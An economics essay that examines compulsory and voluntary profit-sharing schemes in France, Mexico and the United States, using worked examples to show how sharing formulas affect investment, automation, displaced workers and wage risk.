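A simpler comparison would have given the opposite impression. In the same data, a firm's wages were 5.3 percentage points lower as a share of value added when it shared profit than when it did not. Nimier-David and colleagues suggest that firms may choose to share profit when they are doing unusually well, which temporarily lowers the share going to wages. This is a strong reason for caution about studies of voluntary schemes, most of which relied on such comparisons.

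In records for individual workers, the average worker's total pay rose by 3.5% (confidence interval 2.0 to 5.0%), with no significant change in the base wage. Clerks and manual workers gained about 4.2% (2.6 to 5.8%), and supervisors and technicians gained about as much. Managers and engineers didn't gain measurably, because their base wages grew more slowly, but the estimates for this group are imprecise. The researchers also had to work out each worker's bonus from the firm's total and the worker's wage.

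Nimier-David and colleagues think the difference comes from how easily employers can adjust wages. A high minimum wage and collective agreements protect the wages of lower-paid French workers, while managers' pay is more negotiable. If they are right, the same law might do less for workers in a country with weaker wage floors.

The lower-paid workers received the bonus on top of an unchanged wage, so it gave their employers no reason to prefer them to machines. The managers, who gained nothing, were the only group whose guaranteed pay fell relative to the cost of machines.

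The scheme also looks less favourable to low earners across the whole economy than within a firm. France's Conseil d'analyse économique, which advises the government, reported in 2023 that profit-related schemes made up about twice as large a share of pay for the top fifth of earners as for the bottom two-fifths. Large, profitable companies employ more highly qualified people. Compulsory profit sharing paid out €6.9 billion in 2021, and all French schemes together came to only about 1% of GDP.

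The council found that most of the voluntary schemes partly replaced wages, whereas the compulsory one didn't. Sraer wrote the council's report with two other economists and also worked on the study of the compulsory scheme, so the report and the study aren't independent. The pattern is still plausible and fits the Canadian evidence that low-wage employers used profit sharing in place of fixed pay.

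### Investment and productivity

Investment in the affected firms did not fall measurably after 1991, although it should have if sharing profit discouraged investment. Annual investment averaged 13% of the value of a firm's physical assets. Compared with the other two groups combined, it rose by 0.02 percentage points in the affected firms (confidence interval −0.6 to +0.6).

Only about 30% of the affected firms began to share profit because of the reform. Dividing the estimate by that 30% gives a range for the effect on those firms, from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 2.0, so a moderate fall is still possible. Two of the other measures declined significantly relative to one comparison group, but neither did relative to both.

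The French formula should have only a small effect in theory. In the model that Nimier-David and colleagues used, if wages don't adjust, sharing raises the yearly cost of capital by

e × (r − 5%) × θ / (1 − θ × (1 − t))

where e is the fraction of the firm's assets that its owners have financed, r is the return they require, t is the tax rate, and θ is the share of excess profit that goes to workers. The affected firms had an equity fraction of only 17%. With a required return of 12.8%, a θ of 0.27 and a tax rate of 33%, the formula gives an increase of about 0.4 percentage points on a cost of capital of 22%. Nimier-David and colleagues calculate that this would reduce investment by about 0.8 points, which is well inside the range above.

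They attribute the small effect to the 5% allowance. But by the same formula, profit-sharing would have raised the cost of capital by only 0.7 points without the allowance, compared with 0.4 with it. The firms' heavy use of debt seems to have mattered more. If the owners had financed everything themselves, the increase would have been about 2.6 points even with the allowance. The French result is therefore less reassuring for companies that buy their machines out of retained profit.

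The law didn't raise productivity either, although de Gaulle's government had hoped it would. The main estimate is a fall of 0.4%, with a confidence interval from −1.2% to +0.4%. Even after scaling the estimate to the 30% of firms that began sharing profits, a gain of more than about 1.2% is unlikely. The studies of voluntary schemes had typically found gains of around 4%. Sick leave and overtime didn't change under the law.

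Selection probably explains part of that gap, but workers may also respond differently to a bonus their employer offers than to one the law requires. Nimier-David and colleagues consider the productivity result the hardest to generalize to voluntary schemes.

Firms also did not appear to hide profit. Their excess profit as a share of value added moved in line with that of the comparison groups (a difference of 0.01 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −0.2 to +0.2). Nimier-David and colleagues suggest that workers' councils monitored firms, since each euro of diverted profit cost the workforce 10 to 15 cents, and some councils hire accountants to check the formula. But another article of the Labour Code bars workers from disputing the profit and equity figures once an auditor or tax inspector has certified them, so certification may do more than the councils to explain why firms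 did not appear to hide profit.

### When machines replace the wages in the formula

The last term of the formula, wages divided by value added, makes little difference while a firm's labour share is steady, but it matters a great deal if machines replace a large part of the workforce.

Suppose the example firm pays a fixed wage of 50 and is subject to the French law. It replaces 40 workers with machines that cost 30 each, and profit rises from 1,500 to 2,300. The result depends on whether the firm owns the machines, because depreciation and interest on its own machines count towards value added, but services bought from other firms don't. The French tax authority's guidance, BOFiP's *BIC* (2013), defines value added as the sum of staff costs, most taxes, interest, depreciation, provisions and current profit before tax.

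| | Before machines | Machines owned, bought with loans | Machines rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,500 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Wages | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Value added | 6,500 | 6,500 | 5,300 |
| Half of wages over value added | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| Pool before tax and the equity deduction | 577 | 531 | 651 |
| Pool with tax at one-third and equity of 6,000 | 269 | 285 | 349 |

In the simplest version with owned machines, profit rises by 53% and the pool falls by 8%. Tax and the equity deduction can turn that fall into a rise, but of only 6%, because a fixed deduction is a smaller share of a larger profit. The insiders do better than these totals suggest, since 60 people now share the pool instead of 100. In the simplest version, their average bonus rises from 5.8 to 8.8.

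The owners also have a slight extra reason to automate, because replacing a worker lowers the fraction of excess profit they must share as well as the wage bill. With tax at one-third and equity of 6,000, they would gain from replacing the first worker, who is paid 50, with an owned machine costing 53. Under the share contract, the limit is 40. A profit-sharing law can therefore encourage automation slightly if its formula depends on the labour share.

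French firms in the 1990s didn't visibly respond to this incentive. In the affected group, the labour share as the formula defines it rose by an estimated 0.2 points (confidence interval −0.1 to +0.4), and capital per worker fell by an estimated 0.9% (−2.2% to +0.4%). If the law had led firms to replace workers with machines on any scale, capital per worker should have risen.

The study did not test large-scale automation. It followed firms of 55 to 85 employees for seven years, during which wages were a fairly steady share of the firms' income. Its investment figures cover physical assets but not software. They also don't separate machines that replace workers from machines that help them, so an increase in one could offset a decrease in the other.

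The model used by Nimier-David and colleagues also leaves out the fall in the labour share that automation can cause. It treats the workers' fraction of excess profit as constant. They report similar results when this fraction varies with the labour share, but their production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so cheaper machines leave the labour share unchanged. In the example firm, the labour share falls from 77% to 46%.

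### Mexico's simpler rule

Mexico requires companies to share 10% of their profit, dividing half of the pool equally and half in proportion to wages. The formula has no term for the labour share and no allowance for a normal return, so the pool rises in proportion to profit. At the example firm, automation would raise the pool from 150 to 230 and the average insider's bonus from 1.5 to 3.8. The Mexican pool is smaller than the French one before automation, but workers as a group continue to receive 10% of profit however much the firm automates.

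Another weakness of the rule was that a company could avoid it by having no employees of its own. *Mexico’s Ban on Outsourcing Revealed Massive Profit-Sharing Evasion* (Bojórquez Robles, 2025) describes research by the Bank of Mexico and the University of Zurich which found that many companies had hired their workers through outside firms to escape the payment. If the example firm had moved its 100 workers to a staffing company that made almost no profit, they would have kept doing the same jobs but received 10% of the staffing company's profit instead of the firm's.

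Mexico banned this kind of outsourcing in 2021. Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues (2024), in *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes*, found that the ban raised wages without lowering output or employment, but reduced investment and made firms more likely to close. In a 2026 version, Estefan and colleagues report that outsourcing had been associated with lower pay of several kinds, including profit shares and social security. The ban affected all of these at once, so the fall in investment can't be attributed to profit sharing alone.

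Peru is a closer comparison with France. Nimier-David and colleagues cite a study by Tolentino, who used the country's 20-employee threshold and found that compulsory sharing reduced both investment and productivity. Peru's scheme applies to all profit after tax, with no allowance for a normal return, so if the sharecropping objection is right, it should do more harm than the French scheme. The evidence is only suggestive, because firms were already clustering below 20 employees before the scheme began. Other regulations at the same threshold may have caused part of the reductions.

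## Who is in the pool: remaining workers, displaced workers and new hires

Mexican companies cut people out of profit sharing by moving them to another employer's payroll. Replacing workers with machines also cuts them out, since a share of profit normally ends with the job. When the example firm replaces 40 workers with machines costing 30 each, the 60 remaining workers earn 59.3 each and the displaced workers get nothing from the pool. The remaining workers can therefore want a machine for reasons that the owners and the displaced workers don't share.

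### What the insiders gain when a colleague leaves

Replacing one worker saves the base wage of 40 and leaves one person fewer to share the pool. Profit before the bonus starts at 25 per worker, so it can fall by as much as 25 without lowering anyone else's bonus. The insiders gain from any machine for which

m < b + (R − bL) / L = R / L

R / L, the firm's revenue after materials per worker, is 65, so the insiders would gain from a machine costing 60 even though it replaces a worker who cost the firm only 50. If the firm installed 40 of these machines, each insider's pay would rise to 51.3, but the owners would lose 480 a year and 40 workers would lose their jobs. Machines costing 45 would create the same conflict, raising each insider's pay to 55.3 and costing the owners 120.

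Much of this conflict depends on workers knowing in advance who will lose their jobs. If the firm lays people off by seniority, the 60 longest-serving workers know they are safe. Suppose instead that all 100 had the same chance of being laid off, and that anyone who was would immediately find another job paying 42. The workers' average income would then rise only if the machines cost less than 45.

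There is little evidence of insiders pressing for machines, but profit-sharing workers have sometimes accepted changes that save labour. At American Velvet, a New England textile company, workers received about 30% of profit before tax. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971), the company and the union agreed to raise each weaver's load from four looms to six in 1956 and to eight in 1963, with only brief opposition. The bonus may have helped, but so may the fear that the plant would move elsewhere, which two professors who studied the company considered a powerful incentive.

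### New hires and the firm that maximizes income per worker

The firm's average of 65 also matters for hiring. A new worker who brings in more than that raises everyone's bonus, and one who brings in less dilutes the pool. The owners want to hire anyone who brings in more than the base wage, even if this lowers the other workers' bonuses. For example, a 101st worker who brought in 44 would lower each of the others' bonuses by about $83 a year.

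In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward worked out what happens if the workers make this decision themselves. The workers in his model run the firm and try to make income per worker as large as possible. If F stands for the firm's fixed payments, such as interest, they choose the number of members at which

r = (R − F) / L

where r is the revenue after materials that the last member brings in. Above that number, each extra member brings in less than the average income and pulls it down.

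Suppose the example firm's workers have bought out the owners with a loan that costs 1,500 a year. Each member still earns 50, which is exactly what the last one to join brings in. If customers start paying more and revenue after materials rises by 10%, income per member goes up to 56.5, but the last member brings in only 55, so the others would earn slightly more without that person. If revenue falls by 10% instead, income per member drops to 43.5 and the last member brings in 45, so the members have a reason to recruit. They therefore have an incentive to shrink the firm in good times and expand it in bad ones, whereas a firm that pays a fixed wage does the opposite.

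Weitzman called these results "rather perverse" and acknowledged that the model might not fit real cooperatives, whose members may be reluctant to expel a colleague just because prices have gone up. He thought cooperatives were more likely to stop admitting members. The Russian economist Tugan-Baranovsky, whose analysis Weitzman admired, had argued that members of a successful cooperative earn more by hiring outsiders at the going wage than by sharing the surplus with them, so the members gradually become capitalists and the newcomers become ordinary employees.

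Members of a worker-owned firm would also replace a colleague with a cheap enough machine. They are less eager to do so than insiders under the share contract because they pay the machine's whole cost. Here are the limits for the example firm:

| Who decides | They gain if a machine costs less than |
|---|---|
| Owners paying a fixed wage | 50 |
| Owners under the share contract | 40 |
| Insiders under the share contract | 65 |
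| Members of a worker-owned firm who would keep their places | 50 |
| All 100 workers under the share contract, before they know who must go | 45 |

Giving workers a vote on machines could therefore speed up automation, if the 60 who were safe outvoted the other 40.

### Weitzman's answer to dilution

Weitzman accepted that workers might resent new colleagues who diluted the pool. But if most firms shared profit, he expected labour to be so scarce that a firm could add only a few people at a time, mostly from other profit-sharing firms. Workers would hardly notice the effect on their bonuses because so many other things change a year's profit. They would also gain more by raising productivity than by keeping people out. Restrictions on hiring would matter only where senior workers were protecting pay above the going rate, since otherwise nobody would want to join the firm. As a safeguard,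 Weitzman would have given tax relief only to share plans whose unions agreed not to restrict hiring.

Weitzman seems right about ordinary hiring. One recruit would cost each existing worker $83, less than 0.2% of their pay, and even ten would cost each only about $760. A firm that switched to profit sharing on its own would have more trouble, as he acknowledged, because its new hires would lower the original workers' pay without a general boom to make up for it.

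Weitzman's answer is less convincing for machines. He asked whether anyone could imagine a union pressing an employer to lay off some of its members. But at the example firm, replacing 40 people with machines costing 45 would be worth $5,300 a year to each of the other 60, a gain they would all notice. Weitzman's exception for workers paid above the market rate also covers many of the jobs at issue, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation had fallen disproportionately on such jobs. And if machines displaced many people at once, labour might no longer be scarce.

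### Meade's labour–capital partnership

The British economist James Meade proposed to solve the dilution problem by giving up equal pay for equal work. P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for Labor–Capital Partnership* describes his partnership, in which investors hold Capital Shares, workers hold Labour Shares, and both kinds pay the same dividend. Investors and workers manage the business jointly. The partnership cancels a worker's Labour Shares when that worker leaves, and new workers can receive fewer shares than existing members who do the same job.

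The example firm has 6,500 left after materials, so it could issue 1,500 Capital Shares and give each worker 50 Labour Shares, with every share paying 1. Suppose a new worker would bring in 44 and could earn 42 elsewhere. If the new worker received 50 shares, income of 6,544 would have to cover 6,550 shares, and the dividend would fall. If they received 42 shares instead, the same income would cover 6,542 shares, and the dividend would rise slightly. The partnership can gain by admitting anyone who would bring in more than they could earn elsewhere.

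Weitzman doubted that this would last. He thought the terms offered to newcomers could become as hard to change as ordinary wages, and that most American workers would see unequal pay for the same job as unfair. He had also noticed that when companies paid new recruits on a lower scale, the recruits eventually outnumbered the older workers and had little reason to defend the older workers' higher pay. A partnership with high staff turnover would have this problem sooner than one that rarely hired.

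The effect of Meade's scheme on automation depends on whether losing a job to a machine counts as leaving. Suppose it does, and machines costing 45 replace 40 people. Income after paying for the machines is 4,700, and 4,500 shares remain. Each insider gets 52.2 and the investors get 1,567, so both groups gain at the expense of the 40 people replaced.

If displaced workers could keep their shares, the same 4,700 would have to cover all 6,500 shares, and nobody would want the machines. To avoid this, the partnership would have to buy the shares back. A worker who could earn 42 elsewhere would agree to leave for anything above 8 a year. Replacing that worker would save 50 in dividends and cost 8 plus the price of the machine, so the partnership would gain only if the machine cost less than 42. That is also the price below which replacing the worker is not wasteful. In practice, some of the 40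 might hold out for more, which could delay the machines or block them.

### The West Coast docks

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States had work rules that made it harder to introduce machines. The rules limited the size of loads, set the number of men in a gang and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo more than once. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rules had made dock costs there the highest in the country. Leaders of their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, expected machines to reduce work and decided to ask for something in return for giving up the rules.

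The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men, as long as they didn't impose an onerous workload on individuals. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million.

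The employers paid a fixed amount into the fund to buy out the work rules, rather than a share of their profits. This came to about $500 a year for each of some 10,000 full-time longshoremen, however much the employers saved. Because adding machines didn't increase the payment, the fund didn't discourage employers from mechanizing. But the union had no claim on savings beyond the agreed sum, and if the money ran short, benefits would fall in proportion.

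One part of the fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if a man's work fell below 35 hours because of the new methods, but not if it fell because trade had declined. The other part paid death and disability benefits and encouraged older men to leave. A man who retired could receive $7,920 on top of his pension, either in a lump sum or as $220 a month for three years.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and it shrank as they retired or left. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains that partially registered "B" men could not claim the agreement's benefits. They probably had the most to fear from machines, since they got work only when the list of fully registered "A" men ran out. Some younger workers also complained that the agreement was an "old man's contract" that spent its money on pensions.

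The guarantee was not needed in the first five years because there was plenty of work. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* attributes much of the boom in San Francisco to the Vietnam War, and Air Freight News points to growing trade with Asia. When the agreement came up for renewal in 1966, about $13 million was left in the wage fund, which had been set aside for people who lost work to machines. The union asked to drop the guarantee, and the money went to workers who had kept their jobs, with each eligible member receiving $1,223.

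Employers put another $34.5 million into the fund for the next five years, but the union had underestimated how quickly shipping containers would spread. Firms began packing and unpacking containers at stations away from the docks, where members of another union did the work. A 1969 supplement was meant to bring those jobs back. Between 1960 and 1970, hours worked fell from 23.5 million to 19.6 million, and union membership dropped by 15% over roughly the same years. The second agreement ran out in mid-1971, and the dockworkers went on strike on 1 July.

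Some of the bargain survives. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), the union has allowed employers to automate terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits, and registered workers who can't get full-time work, including those affected by new technology, can qualify for a guaranteed weekly income. The employers also point out that paid hours rose more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. That doesn't show automation created work, since the automated terminals may have taken ships from the others or been growing faster anyway. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) notes that even if ports protect existing jobs, they may need fewer workers over time, so the workforce and the union could both shrink.

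### Kaiser Steel

Kaiser Steel's plan was closer to profit sharing, because what its workers received depended on how much the company saved. During the American steel strike of 1959, Kaiser broke with the other companies and agreed with the United Steelworkers to set up a committee of company, union and public representatives. The committee spent more than two years designing a plan for the 7,000 employees the union represented at the Fontana works in California. According to Time, 74% of those voting approved it, and it took effect on 1 March 1963.

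The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* printed the text. Each month the company compared the cost of making a ton of steel with the 1961 cost, after adjusting for inflation. Workers received 32.5% of any saving in labour, materials and supplies, roughly labour's average share of production costs over ten years. *Time* reported that the company saved $962,000 in the first month and that 3,930 employees received bonuses averaging $79.

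When new equipment reduced costs in an existing part of the works, the company deducted one-sixtieth of the equipment's price each month, or a third of the saving if that was smaller, before calculating the workers' share. It deducted nothing for an entirely new process, such as a new oxygen furnace. The plan therefore used a form of net sharing for improvements and gross sharing for the largest investments, where the sharecropping objection is strongest.

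The job guarantee was more generous than a profit share alone. Kaiser could not lay off anyone because of new technology or better working methods. People whose jobs disappeared could go into an "employment reserve", and the company gave them other work around the plant until a permanent job came up. Anyone who had to take a lower-paid job received the difference in pay for up to a year. Kaiser deducted these payments from the savings before workers received their share, so workers as a group paid 32.5% of the cost and Kaiser paid the rest. The wages of people in the reserve presumably also reduced the savings to be shared, since the formula used actual labour costs.

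New employees had to work for 26 weekly pay periods before the guarantee covered them. Kaiser could still lay people off if it produced less steel or changed its products. The plan protected people who already worked at Fontana, but Kaiser did not have to replace those who left, so the number of jobs could fall as workers retired. Kaiser offered vacancies to outsiders only after everyone in the reserve or on layoff had had a chance to fill them.

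In the plan's first year, bonuses averaged about 18% of standard hourly wages, counting money put aside for later pay rises, and Kaiser went from a loss of $5.2 million in 1962 to a profit of $11.3 million in 1963. But by 1965 the monthly bonuses had fallen to 5.3% of standard wages, partly because Kaiser had promised to match pay rises elsewhere in the steel industry and took much of the cost out of the workers' share.

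The plan also split the workforce. Some employees had stayed on older incentive schemes, which paid them for the output of their own group. When the plantwide bonus fell, workers who had given up these schemes earned less than colleagues who had kept them. In 1967 workers voted by nearly two to one to keep a revised plan until February 1972, under which Kaiser paid the full cost of matching industry pay rises. Bonuses recovered to 18.4% in 1969, then fell to 12.3% in 1970, and the formula produced no payment in February 1971. The share of workers taking part dropped from 73% in 1965 to 57% in 1970. Only one other steel company, Alan Wood, set up a similar plan.

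The job guarantee worked better than the bonus. The Bureau of Labor Statistics judged that the reserve and the temporary pay protection had reduced resistance to modernization, particularly among clerical and technical staff, at very modest cost to the company. The guarantee might have cost much more if machines had replaced 40% of the workforce at once, because too few people would have retired each year to open up jobs for those displaced.

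### Paying displaced workers out of the saving

A firm that can't find other work for displaced employees can give them severance pay. At the meatpacker Armour, which began closing a series of plants in the late 1950s, more than two-thirds of the displaced workers took it, receiving about $2,000 on average. The money helped, but many still couldn't find work or had to accept lower pay. The payments also discouraged people from moving to other Armour plants. Only three of the 800 workers eligible to transfer from Fort Worth did so permanently.

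The effect of severance on automation depends on who pays for it. Suppose machines costing 30 replace 40 people at the example firm, and each receives a year's pay of 50 in five yearly instalments. The total cost is 400 a year. The firm could deduct this before calculating the bonus pool, take it from the pool, or charge it to the owners alone:

| | No severance | Deducted before sharing | Taken from the pool | Paid by the owners |
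|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep | 1,740 | 1,500 | 1,740 | 1,340 |
| Pay per insider | 59.3 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| Each displaced worker receives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners gain while paying severance if m is below | 40 | 30 | 40 | 23.3 |
| Insiders gain while paying severance if m is below | 65 | 55 | 40 | 65 |

Taking the money from the pool looks like the best of these arrangements. The 400 equals the bonuses the displaced workers used to receive, so the insiders give up only money that would otherwise have passed to them. They still earn more than the original 50, and they no longer gain from machines that the owners would refuse. The difficulty is political, because insiders would have to accept 52.7 when they could have had 59.3.

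Whether 50 is enough depends on how soon the worker finds another job and what it pays. A worker who immediately found a job at 42 would lose 8 a year, so the severance would cover more than six years of the loss. A worker who was unemployed for the whole first year would lose 50 in that year alone and would need the money straight away. A firm could instead make up the difference between old and new earnings. When Amtrak took over American passenger trains in 1971 and cut many routes, railroads had to pay displaced workers their full wages for up to six years, minus anything they earned elsewhere. At the example firm, this would cost 320 a year if all 40 people found jobs at 42, but 2,000 if none did. Guaranteeing their old earnings would also give them less reason to look for a job.

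The contract could also divide the pool by the original headcount, so that the firm always split it into 100 parts and displaced workers kept theirs. With machines costing 30, each part would pay 11.6. An insider would earn 51.6, and a displaced worker with another job at 42 would have 53.6. Insiders would gain only if the whole pool grew, so they and the owners would both want machines that cost less than 40 and refuse those that cost more. Their interests would match only if the displaced workers received their parts. If the firm split the pool into 100 parts and paid only the 60 people still employed, the owners would keep the rest and would gain by installing all 40 machines at any cost up to about 53 each, which is more than the limit under a fixed wage.

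A continuing share is riskier than severance because it depends on the firm's future profits, and such payments can shrink quickly, as Kaiser's bonuses did. It also has to end at some point, or make room for new employees. If the example firm later hired 20 people and gave each an equal share, the pool would have 120 claimants, and the 40 who had left would collect a third of it.

People who still have jobs may also try to take the money back. When recordings replaced live music on American radio, the musicians' union won a royalty on record sales, which went into a fund that paid musicians to give free public concerts. By the late 1960s the fund was employing more than 300,000 musicians a year, whether or not they belonged to the union. But the musicians who made the records resented receiving none of the royalty, and some on the West Coast left the union. In 1964 the union halved the payments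 for concerts and gave the other half to the recording musicians. More recently, workers at Samsung and its subcontractors have disagreed about who deserves a share.

Severance and continuing shares still go only to people who once worked at the firm. *Automation and the State*, a 1960s essay in *Commentary*, objected that profit sharing, severance and early retirement did nothing for a worker displaced the year before, or for a young person just out of school. If the example firm installs machines instead of hiring 40 young people to replace retiring workers, nobody loses a job, so nobody qualifies for compensation. Those 40 could gain directly only from a scheme open to people who never worked there, such as a fund for all citizens.

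## Risk, effort and why fixed wages remain the norm

A worker whose pay depends on profit earns less in bad years. Owners can usually bear a bad year more easily than workers can, which is the oldest economic argument for keeping pay fixed. Supporters of profit sharing reply that it protects jobs and makes people work harder, but most firms still pay a fixed wage.

### The wage as insurance

An investor can own small pieces of hundreds of firms, so one firm's bad year hardly matters. A worker usually has one job and can't sell part of their future earnings or easily borrow against them. Both sides could therefore gain if the owners took on the risk and paid a steady wage slightly below what workers would earn on average under profit-sharing.

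Martin Baily and Costas Azariadis developed this idea in the mid-1970s into a theory of *implicit contracts*. Rosen (1985) explains in *Implicit Contracts* that the theory treats a job as if worker and firm had agreed in advance on pay and hours for every situation that might arise, though they write little of it down. The worker is paid less than the value of their work in good years, which is in effect an insurance premium, and more than that value in bad years, which is the payout. An ordinary insurer would struggle to sell such a policy because the worker and the employer control the events it would cover.

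Suppose the price of the example firm's product varies, so that revenue is 1,000 above normal in half the years and 1,000 below normal in the other half. If the last worker hired brings in 50 in a normal year, they bring in about 57.7 in a good year and 42.3 in a bad one. A fixed wage of 50 works like insurance, because the worker receives 7.7 less than they bring in during good years and 7.7 more in bad ones. Under the share contract, with its base wage of 40 and share rate of 40%, everyone's pay is 54 in good years and 46 in bad ones.

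Economists often assume that a 1% change in income matters equally to people at every income level. On that assumption, pay that alternates between $54,000 and $46,000 is worth the same as a steady $49,840 (the square root of 54,000 × 46,000), so a worker would give up about $160 a year to avoid the swings. With no base wage and a share rate of 77%, pay would alternate between $42,300 and $57,700, and the worker would give up about $600 a year. The cost of risk grows roughly with the square of the swing, so a moderate profit share costs workers much less than a large one. Workers with savings would give up even less to avoid the swings.

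If workers strongly disliked income risk, risky jobs would have to pay noticeably more. The studies Rosen reviewed found slightly higher pay in jobs with more layoffs, but no reliable premium for uncertainty itself. This suggests that workers value the insurance that fixed wages provide, but perhaps not enough for it to explain on its own why fixed wages are so common.

### A bad year at the example firm

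In one of the bad years, revenue falls from 8,000 to 7,000 and materials still cost 1,500. A fixed-wage firm can keep everyone or dismiss some of them. The 20 people it might dismiss would bring in about 46 each on average if they stayed.

| | Normal year | Fixed wage, all kept | Fixed wage, 20 dismissed | Profit sharing, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after materials | 6,500 | 5,500 | 4,580 | 5,500 |
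| Pay per remaining worker | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Total worker pay | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| Owners keep | 1,500 | 500 | 580 | 900 |

The fixed-wage owners gain 80 by dismissing the 20 people. The profit-sharing owners have no reason to dismiss anyone, because even the last worker brings in 42.3 and the base wage is 40. Each worker gives up 4, and the owners lose 600 instead of 1,000. But if revenue fell by more than 1,300, the last worker would bring in less than 40, and the profit-sharing firm would start dismissing people too.

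Weitzman answered the insurance argument with this point. He argued that a fixed wage stabilises the income of people who keep their jobs by putting the risk of unemployment on those with the least seniority. In the example, workers as a group lose 1,000 in the bad year under the fixed wage and 400 under profit sharing.

The better contract for a worker therefore depends on their chance of dismissal. Suppose the 20 people each spend half the bad year out of work without pay. If all 100 workers are equally likely to be among them, the fixed wage is worth about 46.7 a year by the same measure as before, compared with 49.8 for the share contract. But a worker with enough seniority to be safe from dismissal gets the full 50 from the fixed wage, and so is better off with it.

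Weitzman went further and called the advantages of profit sharing for society enormous, because unemployment destroys output while a fluctuating bonus mostly moves money between people. He thought it would be very hard to construct a realistic case in which putting about 20% of pay into a profit share did not leave society better off. The example firm and its workers have 5,500 to divide if everyone stays and 4,580 after the dismissals, so 920 of output is lost while the 20 people are idle. If they all moved straight to jobs where they produced 42 each, the loss would be only 80. Weitzman's conclusion therefore depends on dismissed workers staying unemployed for some time and on profit-sharing firms keeping workers on in a downturn. American and British company records gave only weak support for the second condition.

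An ordinary fixed wage is not the contract that implicit-contract theory describes. A complete contract would settle who works in a bad year as well as the wage. If the last worker could earn 42 elsewhere and brings in 42.3, the firm would keep them and still pay 50. If dismissing workers made sense, the firm would compensate them until they were no worse off than those who stayed. Rosen concludes that involuntary layoffs can arise only when contracts are incomplete.

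The weak point is that the owners may break an unwritten promise, because they lose 7.7 by keeping the last worker in a bad year. But they have a reason to keep it if they will need the same people later. Rosen cites Martin Feldstein's finding that over 70% of American layoffs were temporary, with most of the workers returning to their old employer. This reason is weaker when the firm replaces a worker with a machine, because it doesn't expect to need the worker back.

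### When a rival automates

A share in the employer's profit pays well if the employer automates successfully and the worker stays. With machines costing 30, each of the 60 insiders at the example firm earns 59.3. But the share pays badly if another firm automates first.

Suppose a rival develops a machine that the example firm can't get, cuts its price by a quarter, and forces the example firm to do the same. Revenue falls to 6,000. Profit before the bonus drops from 2,500 to 500, and the bonus from 10 per worker to 2. The last worker now brings in about 35, less than the base wage, so the owners start dismissing people. An investor who owned shares in both firms might make up the loss on one with a gain on the other, but a worker at the example firm loses most of the bonus and may then lose the job for the same reason.

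The fixed-wage firm isn't safer in this case. If it kept all 100 workers, it would start making a loss once the price had fallen by about 19%, compared with 31% for the profit-sharing firm. The profit-sharing firm's lower base wage gives it more time to find a machine of its own, but its workers bear the cost through smaller bonuses.

A falling bonus can also warn workers. Weitzman pointed out that both contracts eventually move workers out of failing firms. Under a fixed wage, workers learn that their firm is failing when it lays them off, and they have to look for a new job while unemployed. Under profit sharing, their pay falls first, so they can look while they still have a job. When the worker's own firm automates, the bonus rises instead. If the example firm replaced 20 people with machines costing 30, pay for the other 80 would rise to 53.5, which would give them little warning that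 20 more jobs were about to go.

Pooling bonuses across many firms would spread the risk. In *A Solution to the Allocation-Distribution Dilemma*, Pedersen (1992) proposed an equalisation fund into which every firm would pay its workers' share of profit. Each employed person would receive the average payment. Workers at the example firm would then receive part of an automated rival's profit, and would keep receiving it if they changed employers.

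But the fund would remove the protection against machines. When every employer's workers receive the same bonus, a firm can attract people only with its base wage. Pedersen showed that in a competitive labour market, the base wage would rise to the old fixed wage, with the fund's payment on top. At the example firm, the owners would again install any machine costing less than 50. Pedersen found that no firm would join voluntarily, because its owners would also pay more for labour.

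### Whether a share of profit makes people work harder

Workers might accept the risk if profit sharing made the firm productive enough to pay them more on average. But each of n workers receives only θ/n of the profit from their own extra effort. At the example firm that is 0.4%, or $4 of every $1,000 that a worker's extra effort adds to profit.

If all 100 workers did the same, each would get $400. They would all be better off if they were willing to make the effort for less than $400, but each would do better still by leaving the effort to the others. This is the *free-rider problem*. In *To Share or Not to Share?*, Jerger and Michaelis (2007) consider it serious enough to leave effort out of their model of profit sharing. They suggest that in studies where profit-sharing firms are more productive, the firms may have been more productive already and decided that their workers deserved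 a share. Or the firms may have tied payments to individual results, which is possible in some manual jobs but not in most modern work.

The usual reply is that workers watch each other. Suppose a colleague's slacking costs the example firm $10,000 a year in profit. Each of the other workers loses $40 under the share contract and nothing under a fixed wage. That $40 is little reason to confront a colleague, and everyone would again prefer somebody else to do it. Confronting a slacker is easier in teams, according to IZA World of Labor, because slacking makes the other members' own work harder and anyone who objects can expect their support.

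Several of the studies reviewed by IZA World of Labor fit this explanation. In two large American data sets, workers were most likely to confront a slacking colleague if their company had some form of profit sharing and they worked in teams or took part in decisions. In Germany, larger workplaces were less likely than smaller ones to share profits, but only among workplaces that did not use teams. At a Finnish food-processing plant, group bonuses and teamwork raised productivity more together than separately.

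If free riding is the main obstacle, profit-sharing should work better in small firms, but the evidence is mixed. Kruse found larger productivity gains in small American companies. In Canada, the gains after adoption did not depend significantly on workplace size, though they were smaller where more workers belonged to a union. IZA World of Labor suggests that unions may discourage members from acting against each other. People who dislike slackers may also choose to work for firms that share profit, so the American result doesn't prove that the bonus changed anyone's behaviour. Mutual monitoring probably explains some of the gains in voluntary schemes, but France's compulsory scheme, in which the bonuses were small, didn't raise productivity.

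Automation also depends on workers telling their employer what a machine could do. If a worker at the example firm suggests a machine costing 30 that replaces one colleague, each remaining worker's pay rises by $141 a year. If the machine replaces the worker who suggested it, they lose $50,000 until they find another job. A profit share therefore gives workers a very small reward for ideas about automating someone else's work, but no reason to offer ideas about automating their own. Babbage's separate reward for inventors would be a stronger incentive.

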